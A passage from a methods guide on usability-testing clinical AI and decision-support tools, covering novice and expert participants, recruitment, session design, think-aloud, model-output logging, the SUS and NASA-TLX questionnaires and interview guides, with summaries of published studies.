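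All seven nurses were clinically experienced in both rounds, so the results apply only to the bottom row of the grid above and don't show what student nurses would have struggled with. They also come from one hospital and one record system. A patient record only stores and displays what staff enter, so the nurses in Aalborg never had to decide whether to believe a computer's judgment that might be wrong, as users of an AI tool do.

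Repeating the tasks could have made the nurses better at the test without making them better at using the system. Kjeldskov and colleagues think this unlikely, because the tasks resembled the nurses' daily work between tests. Any such effect would also strengthen their main conclusion, since the remaining problems persisted despite the practice.

### What hides problems from each group

A tool expert may have found a way around a fault in the software, so an observer doesn't see it. Kjeldskov and colleagues cite an earlier test of a system for recording nursing assessments. Novices could not complete the form without going back to the patient for more information, and had trouble finding where to enter it. Experienced users had learned to treat the system as a checklist and collected everything it required on the first visit. They had changed their bedside routine to suit the program, which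 a session that began at the keyboard would not have shown.

Tool experts also think in the system's terms. *Does Time Heal?* (Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage, 2005), an earlier report on the same nurses, cites research showing that experts' mental models of how a system works are closer to how it actually works. A nurse who has used the breathing-tube reader for a year knows that the colored box marks the target and may have forgotten that she once took it for the tip of the tube. If asked what the box means, she would answer correctly, and the tester would miss the problem.

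Tool novices miss problems because they never get to them. They may not know that a function exists, or they run out of time on an earlier step. A participant who spends ten minutes finding the patient's X-ray will not discover that the tool handles two X-rays from the same day badly. Novices also tend to feel that the observers are testing them and not the software, so they may blame themselves for a fault and pass over it.

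In *Comparing Computerized Physician Order Entry Usability*, Clarke, Belden and Kim tested a system for ordering drugs and tests with ten novice and seven expert physicians. One novice could not order a chest X-ray because an error message told him to follow "downtime procedures", which he did not understand. Novices also did not know how to place two orders at once. One expert searched the menu for "one month" and missed the option "four weeks". Another typed the date of a future blood test into the comments field instead of the date field. That habit could send the test to the laboratory at the wrong time, and the physician may never have noticed, because physicians do not necessarily learn what happens to an order afterwards.

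An observer can help each group find some of the problems it would otherwise miss. Tool experts need tasks outside their routine, and when they take more steps than necessary, the observer should ask why. Tool novices need at least one task that starts in the middle of the work, at a screen they would not have reached alone.

### Later comparisons of clinicians

Martina Clarke, Jeffery Belden and Min Soon Kim at the University of Missouri ran the closest later studies, again on health records. *How Does Learnability of Primary Care Resident Physicians Increase After Seven Months* (2016) compared ten first-year residents, as novices, with six second- and third-year residents, as experts. The residents did 19 tasks on a record system about three months after the first-years' training, and 12 of the 16 returned for a second round a few months later. The researchers found 31 usability problems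 common to both groups and only four specific to one group.

The two groups in Missouri also performed similarly. The novices successfully completed 92 percent of the steps in the first round and 98 percent in the second, compared with 90 and 97 percent for the experts. The experts were faster, taking 31 seconds per task in the second round while the novices took 40. Clarke and colleagues write that the experts were more proficient on all four of their measures, but the novices had slightly higher task success in both rounds.

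The overlap is much larger than in Aalborg, where 43 of 103 problems appeared in both rounds. The Missouri groups were closer in experience, since even the first-years had used the system for months. Second-year residents also have more experience than first-years in both medicine and the software, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Clarke and colleagues divided the groups by year of training because, they note, nobody has an evidence-based way to measure experience with a record system.

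Their test of the ordering system found seven shared problems and four unique ones. But it adds little independent evidence. The hospital, dates and patient scenario match those in the first round of the larger study, so the two papers seem to report largely the same sessions.

The third Missouri study compared 29 residents across all three years of training. It found 29 common problems and nearly identical performance, with first-, second- and third-years completing 95, 98 and 95 percent of steps. Extra years of training also made little difference when residents changed a medication. The menu offered several similar commands, including "Modify without resending", which let the doctor change the number of tablets. Three of nine first-years, two of eight second-years and four of twelve third-years chose it, while the others picked commands such as "Cancel/Reorder". Seven of the twelve third-years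 did not use a search field that shortens the entry of a diagnosis, compared with three of the nine first-years.

Researchers testing AI tools have also compared novices and experts, but on other outcomes. The AICare researchers compared time, accuracy and ratings by seniority. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), four novice and four more experienced readers of chest X-rays separately rated the convenience and usefulness of AI-assisted reporting. Xie and colleagues tested their chest X-ray tool with six people, including two medical students they classed as novices. While designing it with three other physicians, they had noticed that those who knew more radiology went from the marked areas of the image to the diagnosis, while those who knew less went from the diagnosis to the marked areas. A screen that shows the diagnosis first would suit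 those who knew less better, but the observation comes from only three people.

As of December 2026, no published study of a clinical AI tool appears to have counted the usability problems that novices and experts each met. The best available numbers come from record systems. They suggest that groups with similar exposure to a tool will share most problems and that the most severe ones will appear in the first weeks of use. Nobody has tested whether this holds for AI.

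Questionnaire scores are a poor substitute for the missing counts. *Usability and Quality of UCISAB* describes a test of a program that helps intensive-care staff set infusions of painkillers and sedatives. Residents rated its usability higher than senior doctors did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. Even a clear difference would have shown only that one group rated the program lower, not what problems that group had with it.

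### Finding the participants

Before an AI product is released, almost everybody is a tool novice, so teams can usually find novices easily but hardly any tool experts. The developers know the product best, but they cannot stand in for users because they already know what every label is supposed to mean. Some teams try to close the gap with training. The AICare researchers gave each participant a ten-minute tutorial on a sample case, which brought everybody to the same starting level. Participants still had far less experience than the Danish nurses, who had several hundred hours of use by their second session.

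The realistic ways to find tool experts are to recruit from a hospital that has piloted the tool or to call back the first participants after some months of use. Calling back the same people, as in Aalborg, keeps differences between individuals from affecting the comparison, but some drop out. In the Missouri study, two of the six more experienced residents declined to come back. If the developers have updated the model or the screens in the meantime, the second round also tests a different product.

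Clinical experts are harder to recruit than clinical novices because they have less time. Xie and colleagues invited the 39 referring physicians from their earlier survey, along with other contacts at a local medical center, and recruited six participants, two of whom were students. Experts who volunteer may be unusually keen on technology. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 91 percent of 33 doctors and students agreed that they were open to new technologies, while 63 percent disagreed that they had experience with AI-based diagnosis. Consultants who distrust such tools are less likely to reply to an invitation, and they may meet different problems from enthusiasts.

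Researchers often recruit medical students because many are available near university laboratories. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues (2023), in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-enabled Decision Support*, recruited 34 students from the last two years of a medical degree. Students are the right participants for a tool that teaches beginners or guides them through a scan. They are only substitutes for the intended users when the tool is a risk score that intensive-care nurses will read at night. Students may have trouble with the same menus as the nurses, but they cannot tell the researchers that the alert arrives during the handover between shifts.

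Glaser, Fraterman and colleagues (2025) directly tested the use of substitutes, though with patients rather than clinicians. In *Usability and Usefulness of a Symptom Management Coaching System*, they tried out an app for people receiving immunotherapy for skin or kidney cancer. Thirteen participants had received that treatment. The other eight, the substitutes, were patients with other cancers and relatives who cared for patients. Of the 76 problems found, 23 appeared in both groups, 31 only among the intended users and 22 only among the substitutes.

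Much of the low overlap may again be chance, because only 32 of the 76 problems came from more than one person. The specific problems are more persuasive evidence that the groups differ. The app asks patients to choose a description of their itching. Six of the 13 treated patients found that none of the choices matched their experience, while none of the eight substitutes noticed anything wrong. Seven treated patients and one substitute complained that the app recommended a cream without giving the dose or saying whether they needed a prescription. Glaser and colleagues think a broader group would have been good enough to test functions that did not depend on having had the treatment.

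The same division makes sense for clinical AI. Students can test whether people find the right screen and understand the labels, while the intended users test whether the output fits the decision they have to make. The two groups can give similar overall ratings without being interchangeable. In *Max Well-Being*, a study of a rehabilitation system, university students and medical specialists gave almost the same usability scores, but the students took significantly longer on the hardest of the three tasks.

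The rules are stricter in validation testing, where a manufacturer has to show that people can use a finished medical device safely. Min (2025) acknowledges in *Substituting Proxy Participants for Actual Intended Users in Human Factors Validation Testing* that even there, some intended users are nearly impossible to recruit.

The team should check participants' experience and not rely on job titles. *Fool Me Once?* sought people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. It asked candidates to rate their own skill and then read three X-rays at the level of the British medical student curriculum. The screening form was completed by 223 people, for a study that needed about 80. To check experience with the tool, the team could use the system's log, which records how often a person has opened the tool and which functions they have used. The log would also identify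 people who use the tool daily but have never tried many of its functions.

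## Running a live session: cases, tasks, observation and measures

Clinicians can rarely spare more than an hour, so a team has to plan each session carefully. A session usually starts with consent and a briefing, continues with training and tasks, and ends with questionnaires and a conversation. The moderator, the researcher who runs the session, has to learn how the participant uses the tool without steering them.

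### A 45-minute timetable

*A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care* (Sunchu, Desai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full protocol for testing SMARTLiver. The program gathers the scattered records of patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), calculates risk scores and suggests tasks based on clinical guidelines. It uses no machine learning, but the protocol's timetable would also suit an AI tool. Five clinical staff at Indiana University Health took part: two nurses, a medical assistant, a physician assistant and a liver specialist.

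| Part | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5 | The researcher explains the study, obtains verbal consent and teaches the participant to think aloud |
| Tasks | 15 | The participant works through ten typical tasks while thinking aloud |
| Questions | 10 | The researcher asks about particular features and anything that seemed confusing |
| Questionnaire | 12 | The participant rates 20 statements about the program's usability |

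The parts add up to 42 minutes, which leaves three minutes for delays. Ten tasks in 15 minutes allow 90 seconds each, which is long enough to find a laboratory result but too short to weigh a treatment. A team testing diagnostic or treatment advice therefore needs fewer, longer tasks.

The sessions exposed small faults, such as pop-up notices that interrupted work and dates that appeared in different formats on different screens. The developers then standardized the dates and added each patient's age to the patient list, which users had asked for.

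Participants spent ten minutes discussing the program's faults and possible improvements before they rated it, and the discussion may have influenced their ratings. It would be better to have them fill in the questionnaire straight after the tasks, so that the ratings reflect only their own use and the researcher can then ask about any surprising answers.

### Consent, briefing and training

Sunchu and colleagues told participants that the study was evaluating the software, not them. This matters most for tool novices, who tend to blame themselves for the software's faults. With an AI tool, the moderator should also say that its output can be wrong, as a hospital would tell its staff. The moderator should not say how often or in which cases, because a participant who knows that two of six outputs are wrong will look for those two.

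If real patients are present, they have to agree as well. In *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2019), Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues obtained written consent from the clinicians the day before. On the day, the receptionist gave patients a flyer, and study staff then explained the study to those with suitable symptoms and asked for verbal consent. The researchers paused the recording whenever a patient left the room for a test.

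Training before a session should match what staff would get when the hospital introduces the tool. More training hides problems with labels and instructions, while less causes difficulties that ordinary users would not have. Balatsoukas, Ainsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Verbal Protocols for Assessing the Usability of Clinical Decision Support*, gave every participant the same five minutes of training. The training material can also be part of the test. When Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, tested a program that advises on asthma treatment, eight of their 16 participants worked through only the online training module and its example patients.

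### Choosing the setting

A session can take place with a real patient, with an actor playing one, on a stored record or over a video call. Researchers have less control over what happens in more realistic settings.

Two tools, one for sore throat and one for cough, have gone through three of these stages. They work within the electronic record, where they estimate the risk of strep throat or pneumonia and then offer a matching set of orders. In *“Think aloud” and “Near live” usability testing*, Richardson, Mishuris and colleagues (2017) first gave 12 primary care clinicians written cases. The clinicians' comments mainly helped to make the tools easier to use. When the clinicians then saw mock patients, they expected more of the tools. For instance, the prepared orders seemed less useful because they would not cover everything in the visit.

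The 2019 study followed three clinicians through six visits with real patients. In every visit, the clinician had to leave the tool to look something up elsewhere in the record, often because the patient had asked a question. In half the visits, the patient's history cast doubt on whether the tool applied. Every clinician began writing the visit note at the start, so nobody used the note that the tool would have generated later. The clinicians most valued being able to show patients the risk calculation, a benefit that cannot be seen with written cases. But they were already using the tools in a trial, so some of the differences may come from experience rather than the setting.

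Testing during real visits has drawbacks. Researchers must wait for suitable patients, each clinician sees a different case, and nobody can deliberately show clinicians wrong advice while they are treating someone.

An actor, live or recorded, avoids these drawbacks and keeps the pace of a visit. *Integrating usability testing and think-aloud protocol analysis with "near-live" clinical simulations* (Li, Kannry and colleagues, 2012) describes sessions in which eight clinicians interacted with video clips of trained actors. The encounters lasted about 12 minutes, and in 71 percent of cases the clinician opened the tool after the halfway point. Advice that comes this late can confirm or correct a clinician's judgment but can do little to guide the questions that led to it.

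Simulated visits also show whether clinicians use the tool at all. *Using clinical simulation to evaluate a video telehealth consultation summary application* (O’Brien, Huckvale and colleagues, 2026) paired seven clinicians with simulated patients to test a form for writing a summary during a video call. One clinician never used the form because it felt awkward to type while the patient waited. None of the clinicians opened the mock patient record that the researchers had supplied, so the researchers could not study how information would pass between the record and the form.

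In a session with a replayed record, the participant works through a real patient's stored data up to a chosen moment and then makes a decision. Every participant gets the same case, and the researchers know what the original clinicians did. But the participant can't examine the patient or try a treatment and see how the patient responds, as intensive-care doctors often do when they are unsure.

Remote sessions over a video call with a shared screen make recruitment easier and cost little. They suit tools that exist only on a screen, because they don't show how people handle a device. The Copenhagen team would not have seen students moving the probe blindly, and a team testing a skin camera would not see the user turn the phone.

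Participants may also take advice differently when there is no patient. Morton and colleagues held 16 think-aloud interviews by telephone or video call, and participants who used the asthma program entered details of invented patients. Some saw its recommendations as orders. Seven other clinicians, who had used the program in real asthma reviews, treated the recommendations as options and sometimes rejected them. A team that had stopped after the remote sessions might have spent its effort softening their wording.

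It makes sense to start with the cheaper settings, so that sessions with an actor or a patient aren't spent finding problems like a badly worded button. Morton and colleagues changed the program after each batch of four or five interviews and stopped when participants raised no new barriers. A team that changes the program between batches has to record which version each participant saw.

### Writing the tasks and choosing the cases

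A task should give participants a clinical goal in their own terms. For example, "find out whether this patient needs an X-ray" is a better task than "open the risk calculator", which reveals both the function and its name. A good example comes from *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, in which participants had to open the chart of a patient with heart failure and order the morning's laboratory tests. Nobody mentioned the alert under test, so the researchers could see who noticed it.

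Participants learn as they go, which makes later tasks easier. Balatsoukas and colleagues therefore varied the task order with a Latin square, in which each task appears equally often in each position.

A team testing an AI tool has to deliberately include cases where the model is wrong. If a model errs in one case in ten and a session uses six randomly chosen cases, the chance that a participant sees no error is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Observers of such a session would see only how the participant responds to correct advice. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 throat specialists judged voice recordings before and after seeing a model's assessment. Their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong.

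The wrong outputs should be real mistakes the model made on stored cases, because an invented error may be too obvious or of a kind the model never makes. The session also needs several correct outputs, including some that users will find surprising, so that disagreeing with the model isn't always the right response.

### Thinking aloud and when to help

Observers can see that a participant paused but not why, so in the think-aloud procedure participants say what they are thinking while they work. The moderator briefly demonstrates thinking aloud, then stays quiet. Sunchu and colleagues intervened only to ask participants who fell silent to keep thinking aloud. Balatsoukas and colleagues gave this reminder after 20 seconds of silence.

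Talking during a task could change how people do it. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared working silently with talking while working. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), but asking participants to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance. All the procedures tended to slow people down.

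A moderator who asks "Why do you trust that score?" during a task may prompt the participant to check it, a prompt they wouldn't get on the ward. Moderators should save questions about reasons until the participant has made a decision.

Think-aloud sessions are unsuitable for measuring speed. The research firm MeasuringU, in *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, reports that talking lengthened tasks by about 20 percent and lowered ratings of ease by about 5 percent. However, in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, Sauro, Atkins and Lewis of the same firm report that evaluators found 36 to 50 percent more problems in videos of people thinking aloud than in videos of silent users.

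Moderators should let participants struggle for a while before helping, because helping too early hides a problem, but never helping can waste the rest of the session. In the heart failure test, the moderators waited a few minutes, then pointed out the alert to anyone who had missed it. This let them record that the participant had overlooked the alert and still learn whether its content made sense. A team should decide beforehand how long to wait and write down every instance of help, since completing a task with help doesn't show that users can manage alone.

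A script keeps moderators consistent but does not make them neutral. In *Co-Designing a Clinician-Centered Video Gait Assessment System for Cerebral Palsy*, 19 rehabilitation professionals took part in hour-long online sessions with a fixed script and neutral prompts, but the moderator had helped develop the system and 12 of the participants had been in the group that advised on its design.

### Commentary over a recording

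Thinking aloud is awkward when the participant has to talk to a patient, because a doctor who says "this could be cancer, but the app disagrees" changes the consultation. Some researchers limit thinking aloud to part of the visit. In *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* (Helenason, Ekström and colleagues, 2024), fifteen physicians tested a phone app that checks skin lesions for melanoma. They examined a simulated patient in their usual way and thought aloud only while using the app.

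Participants can instead work normally and comment afterwards while watching a recording of the session. By then they may have forgotten their reasons or may make up better ones, and each session takes longer.

Two comparisons of thinking aloud with commenting afterward reached opposite results. In *The value of Retrospective and Concurrent Think Aloud in formative usability testing*, 16 intensive-care physicians tested a program for querying a patient database. Thinking aloud scored 0.80 for effectiveness in detecting problems, compared with 0.62 for commenting afterward, and took 42 percent less of each physician's time. Commenting afterward did uncover some problems that thinking aloud missed, mainly with terms that the physicians did not use.

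Balatsoukas and colleagues tested a program for analyzing patients' routes through care with 35 medical and nursing students, and recorded problems 1.7 times as often with commentary as with thinking aloud. The gap was widest where students had to interpret what the program showed them. They had trouble interpreting its statistical output 1.35 times per session with commentary and 0.33 times with thinking aloud. Thinking aloud was better at finding problems with manual steps such as editing a diagram.

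The type of commentary probably explains much of the difference. Whenever the recording showed a wrong step, Balatsoukas and colleagues asked the student why they had taken it, what problems followed and how they had tried to solve them, which was closer to an interview than to free commentary. This result gives testers of clinical AI a reason to replay at least the moments when the participant read the model's output, because a user may misread a probability without hesitating or saying anything.

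A study can also use the two methods in sequence. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, residents thought aloud during real patient encounters and later explained their decisions using the transcripts.

### Recording what the model produced

Most usability tests assume that every participant sees the same program, but a language-model assistant may give two doctors different replies to the same question. If one doctor makes a mistake, the cause may be the screen, the wording of the reply or a factual error in it. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, warn that researchers can mistake this variation for a flaw in the interface. They draw on four of their own laboratory studies of in-car assistants and image generators, and recommend logging delays and false statements along with users' actions.

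Developers cannot remove the variation just by adjusting the settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that output can differ between runs even at zero, the lowest value. Companies also change the systems behind their commercial models without notice. Some providers supply a code that reveals such a change, but researchers cannot use it to return to the earlier version.

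The team therefore needs to save the model's name and version, its settings, the date, and every prompt and reply. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, cites an existing guideline that researchers should publish full logs where privacy allows, although its own recommendations do not cover this. Logs are easier to publish when the patients are invented. The team also needs a screen recording, because the log contains the whole reply but does not show whether the participant scrolled down to a warning in its last line.

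Some researchers generate the replies in advance and show everyone the same ones. This makes results comparable and lets the team choose which wrong outputs participants see. But participants cannot ask their own questions, and asking a useful question is one of the steps most likely to go wrong with an assistant. Fixed replies suit a test of how people read and judge an answer, while testing how people obtain one requires the live model, so sessions will differ. Image-reading tools and risk scores are simpler to test because a fixed version normally gives the same output for the same input.

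### Twenty-five doctors and four sepsis cases

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how AI information affects treatment decisions for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They used replayed records, a video call and thinking aloud. Doctors treating sepsis must choose how much fluid to give, whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. Guidelines leave much of this to judgment.

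The participants were 25 fellows, doctors who have finished residency and are training further as specialists. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. After an introduction to the software, the fellows worked through the same four cases, three with AI and one without, and then answered questions. The researchers asked them to imagine preparing for morning rounds and to explain their thinking as if trainees were shadowing them.

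The researchers built seven displays. One listed what was unusual about the patient. Others showed the risk of death or of needing vasopressors, and in some versions the risk changed with the treatment the doctor selected. Another summarized what earlier clinicians had done, and the simplest recommended a treatment. All seven used the records of the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database. Each fellow saw three of the displays, so there were five or six decisions per display for each case where it appeared.

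Fellows were much more likely to consider a treatment when the AI display merely mentioned it. One patient, a man in his 70s, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. All the AI displays for his case mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw one, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. The patient's original doctors had not given diuretics either, and the study did not measure which decision was better.

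Other information led fellows to look again at the patient. For a woman with low blood pressure, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown none. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag spent extra time checking her heart function and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. The model had flagged the disease as a possible reason for caution, so the flag had the opposite effect on these doctors. A list of the patient's typical features had no visible effect on anyone.

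Fellows rarely adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. They were more likely to reconsider when they learned that hardly any earlier clinicians had done what they proposed. All six who saw a recommendation to stop the older man's second vasopressor accepted it, but most fellows favored stopping it anyway.

A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would have missed most of these effects. But the groups were small, and the fellows may have reasoned more carefully than they would on a night shift, because they were told to speak as if teaching trainees. That is close to asking for explanations, which tends to improve performance. The researchers also used each display only on the two cases for which the model gave the fullest information, so the sessions probably understate how often the model would provide nothing useful. Even on these cases, some fellows complained of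 missing answers.

Sivaraman and colleagues picked the cases for their complexity, yet many fellows found some of them straightforward. Trying the cases on one or two clinicians beforehand would show whether the intended users find them difficult.

### Two questionnaires

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements about the whole system, which the user rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable and the even-numbered ones unfavorable, so the scoring reverses the latter:

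SUS = 2.5 × [(sum of odd ratings − 5) + (25 − sum of even ratings)].

Suppose a nurse rates the ten items of the System Usability Scale 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 3. The odd-numbered items add up to 21 and contribute 21 − 5 = 16 points. The even-numbered items add up to 10 and contribute 25 − 10 = 15. The score is 2.5 × (16 + 15) = 77.5 out of 100, which is not a percentage of tasks completed or of satisfied users.

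The melanoma app that Helenason and colleagues tested had a mean score of 84.8, and they regard anything above 80 as high. The sessions and interviews revealed several problems that the developers could not have learned about from the score. Pinching the screen enlarged the web page instead of zooming in properly on the image, the phone turned when physicians adjusted the focus, and some physicians wanted step-by-step instructions.

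The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding the work felt. The user rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, with a high number meaning a poor one. In the full version, the user then looks at each of the 15 possible pairs and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the user picks an item, from 0 to 5, is its weight:

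Workload = (sum of rating × weight) ÷ 15.

A doctor might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 60 (4), effort 70 (3), frustration 40 (2), performance 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The weighted ratings add up to 960, and dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a workload score of 64. The Danish nurses' totals of 1,124 and 602 appear to be sums before this division, which would reduce them to about 75 and 40. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

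Neither questionnaire can pinpoint a problem, because each reduces a session to one number. A user who could not find the zoom and another who misread the result might give identical SUS ratings. High mental demand may come from a confusing display or from a difficult patient. The separate ratings can narrow down the possible problems but not identify the exact one. In the SMARTLiver survey, control over the program's settings scored lowest, but only the participants' comments showed that they wanted to manage the notifications.

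The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of a tool, or the same users before and after months of practice, if the tasks and procedure stay the same. Thinking aloud slightly lowers ratings of ease, so a team should not compare scores from think-aloud sessions with scores from silent ones.

After the questionnaires, the moderator interviews the participants. Once the interview is over, and not before, the moderator should tell them which outputs were wrong and give the right answers. Correcting the errors is particularly important for students, who might otherwise remember a false diagnosis as fact. The moderator should also ask participants not to discuss the cases with colleagues who have yet to take part.

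## Interviewing users after the session

Interviews can help the team learn why users acted as they did in the recorded session. Most researchers use a semi-structured interview, in which they prepare the topics and main questions but can change the order and follow up on the answers. A fixed questionnaire would miss anything the team had not thought of, and answers from a free conversation would be hard to compare.

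### Building the guide

The interviewer works from a guide, usually a page or two of questions. *Systematic methodological review* (Kallio, Pietilä and colleagues, 2016) combined the advice of ten papers on writing such guides. The interviewer asks every participant the main questions and adds follow-up questions when an answer is short or unclear. The interview opens with familiar topics, moves on to harder ones and ends with lighter ones. The tutorial *Perspective Mapping* recommends having only a few main questions, to leave time to explore each one.

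A good question is open-ended, covers one thing and does not suggest its own answer. "What did you make of the score?" is better than "Did you find the score clear and useful?", which invites a yes or no, covers two things and suggests a positive answer. Questions that begin with "why" can sound accusing. A doctor who hears "Why did you ignore the alert?" may start defending the decision. The interviewer can seek much the same information by asking "What was on your mind when the alert came up?"

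To follow up on an answer, the interviewer can repeat the participant's words, ask for an example or stay silent while the participant thinks. Kallio and colleagues also list a technique in which the interviewer seems to know something already. This is risky after a test of clinical AI, because participants may conclude that the interviewer knows the right diagnosis and try to guess it.

The team can test the interview guide by interviewing each other, asking outside specialists to criticize it, or trying it on people like the intended participants. The last option also shows how long the interview takes. *Exploring the Role of Early Career Medical Professionals* tried its guide on four people and refined it before starting.

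### Starting from a particular moment

A user asked "What do you think of the tool?" will probably give a general opinion. To learn about a particular decision, the interviewer can show the user a clip, screenshot or log entry from when they made it.

For *Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making*, researchers chose one to three clips from each clinician's recorded consultations, looking for apparent misunderstandings with the patient and moments when the clinician used or left out a visual aid. In *Identifying Design Opportunities for Adaptive mHealth Interventions That Target General Well-Being*, 23 people who cared for a relative or friend had used an app that sent them advice. The interviewers prepared screenshots of messages each person had received, with the dates and the person's own ratings. They included the most recent messages and some from times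 when the person was doing better or worse.

A test team also needs a rule for choosing which moments to replay. The team could pick one decision in which the user went against the AI, one in which the user followed a wrong output, one long pause and one decision that seemed to go smoothly. If the interviewer shows only mistakes, participants will soon notice and explain each clip as a mistake.

In *Mental model for information processing and decision-making in emergency care*, participants watched a video of their own simulated case during a 15- to 20-minute interview. The interviewer used prompts such as "tell me more about…". A review of similar studies, *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation*, recommends using neutral prompts and letting the participant lead when studying how people make decisions.

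The review could not establish how soon the interview should take place. Only two of the 18 studies that reported the delay held the interview immediately, and the others waited up to two weeks. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, the average gap was 16 days and the longest was 44. A usability team has little reason to wait because the participant is already in the room. During the session, a second observer can note the times of interesting moments so the interviewer can replay them.

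### A sample guide

The guide below would suit a 15-minute interview after a session with the breathing-tube risk score, in which the participant has worked through several replayed cases. All participants get three questions in the same words:

1. "Tell me about the last patient you looked after whose breathing got worse."
2. "This is your screen when the score came up. What were you thinking about just then?"
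3. "What should I have asked you that I didn't?"

The third question comes last. In between, the interviewer asks clinical novices and clinical experts about the same topics in different ways:

| Topic | Clinical novice | Clinical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "What does '60 percent' tell you about this patient?" | "How would you explain '60 percent' to a new nurse?" |
| Decision | "What did you look at before you decided?" | "What did you expect to happen to this patient before you saw the score?" |
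| Disagreement | "When, if ever, did the score surprise you? What did you do next?" | "Where, if anywhere, did your view differ from the score? What did you check?" |
| Gaps | "When, if at all, would you have asked a colleague?" | "What else about this patient mattered to you?" |

Earlier studies give some reason to expect novices and experts to answer differently. In the AICare study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, junior clinicians appeared to build on the system's summary, while senior ones examined the data to test the model's logic. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

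Consultants may feel insulted if asked to define a percentage, but asking them to explain it to a nurse will reveal the same misunderstanding. Novices may find it easier to say when they would have called a colleague than to admit they were lost. Interviewers also need to ask participants who already use the tool at work a question such as "How would you do this on a normal shift?" to learn about any workarounds.

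### Choosing between mock-up alerts

Interviewers can also show users mock-ups of screens that have not been built. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. They then interviewed 11, including six nurses and three physicians, by video call. Each participant saw three pairs of mock-up alerts, chose one from each pair and explained the choice. The researchers based the alerts on a tool in a clinical trial. The tool suggests a different intravenous fluid for infected patients when an algorithm predicts that they would benefit.

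In the first pair, one alert let the clinician accept or reject the new fluid. The other notified the clinician that the system had already ordered it, so the clinician would have to cancel the order to reject it. Ten of the 11 preferred the alert that let them choose. In the second pair, seven preferred an alert with its reasoning and a link to the research over a bare recommendation, and two wanted a short message plus the link. In the third pair, eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI over one that did. A physician who does AI research said that people were "getting burnt out by the term".

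Only the first preference is clear. If 11 people picked at random, at least eight would choose the same version 23 percent of the time, but at least ten would do so only 1 percent of the time. The researchers showed the pairs in a fixed order and varied several features within each pair, so the wording may have influenced the choices. Darla and colleagues warn that the preferred design may work less well, because busy clinicians can miss or postpone an optional alert. Leaving out the mention of AI also conflicts with the clinicians' wish for transparency.

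Five of the participants, all physicians or advanced practice providers, also discussed a patient with septic shock. They were skeptical about using AI to choose the first fluids and antibiotics in an uncomplicated case but more open to it for harder decisions later, such as choosing a vasopressor. In the survey, however, antibiotic selection was the most popular use for AI. Respondents also trusted AI less for critically ill patients (44 percent) than for stable ones (75 percent). The five participants may differ from the 57 survey respondents, but clinicians may also answer differently when they have a particular patient in mind.

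### What clinicians and AI experts want to know

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) compared the views of eight clinicians and eight AI experts, whom they interviewed in the Netherlands in 2024. The AI experts had experience of developing or introducing AI in health care. The interviewer asked clinicians what information they received about AI tools and what they would like to receive, and asked the AI experts what information they provided and what they thought they should provide.

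Everyone then commented on three descriptions of one model. The first was a Model Card, a format from Google that mainly serves developers. The second was Model Facts, a short sheet for clinicians inspired by the fact boxes for medicines. The third followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for journal articles about prediction models.

Both groups thought users should know which patients the developers had trained the model on. The AI experts raised class imbalance, an uneven mix of cases in the training data, before they saw any documents. Clinicians at first worried more generally about whether the data resembled their own patients, and recognized class imbalance as important when they read about it in the TRIPOD-AI example. They might never have asked for this information if the interviewer had only talked to them.

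The groups differed over how to prevent misuse. AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended range. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. Clinicians also found the AUC hard to apply and wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but nobody found any of the three sufficient alone.

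The interviews did not follow a session with a working tool, so these answers describe what clinicians think they would want. Participants themselves doubted that busy colleagues would read disclaimers or references.

### A risk score in daily use

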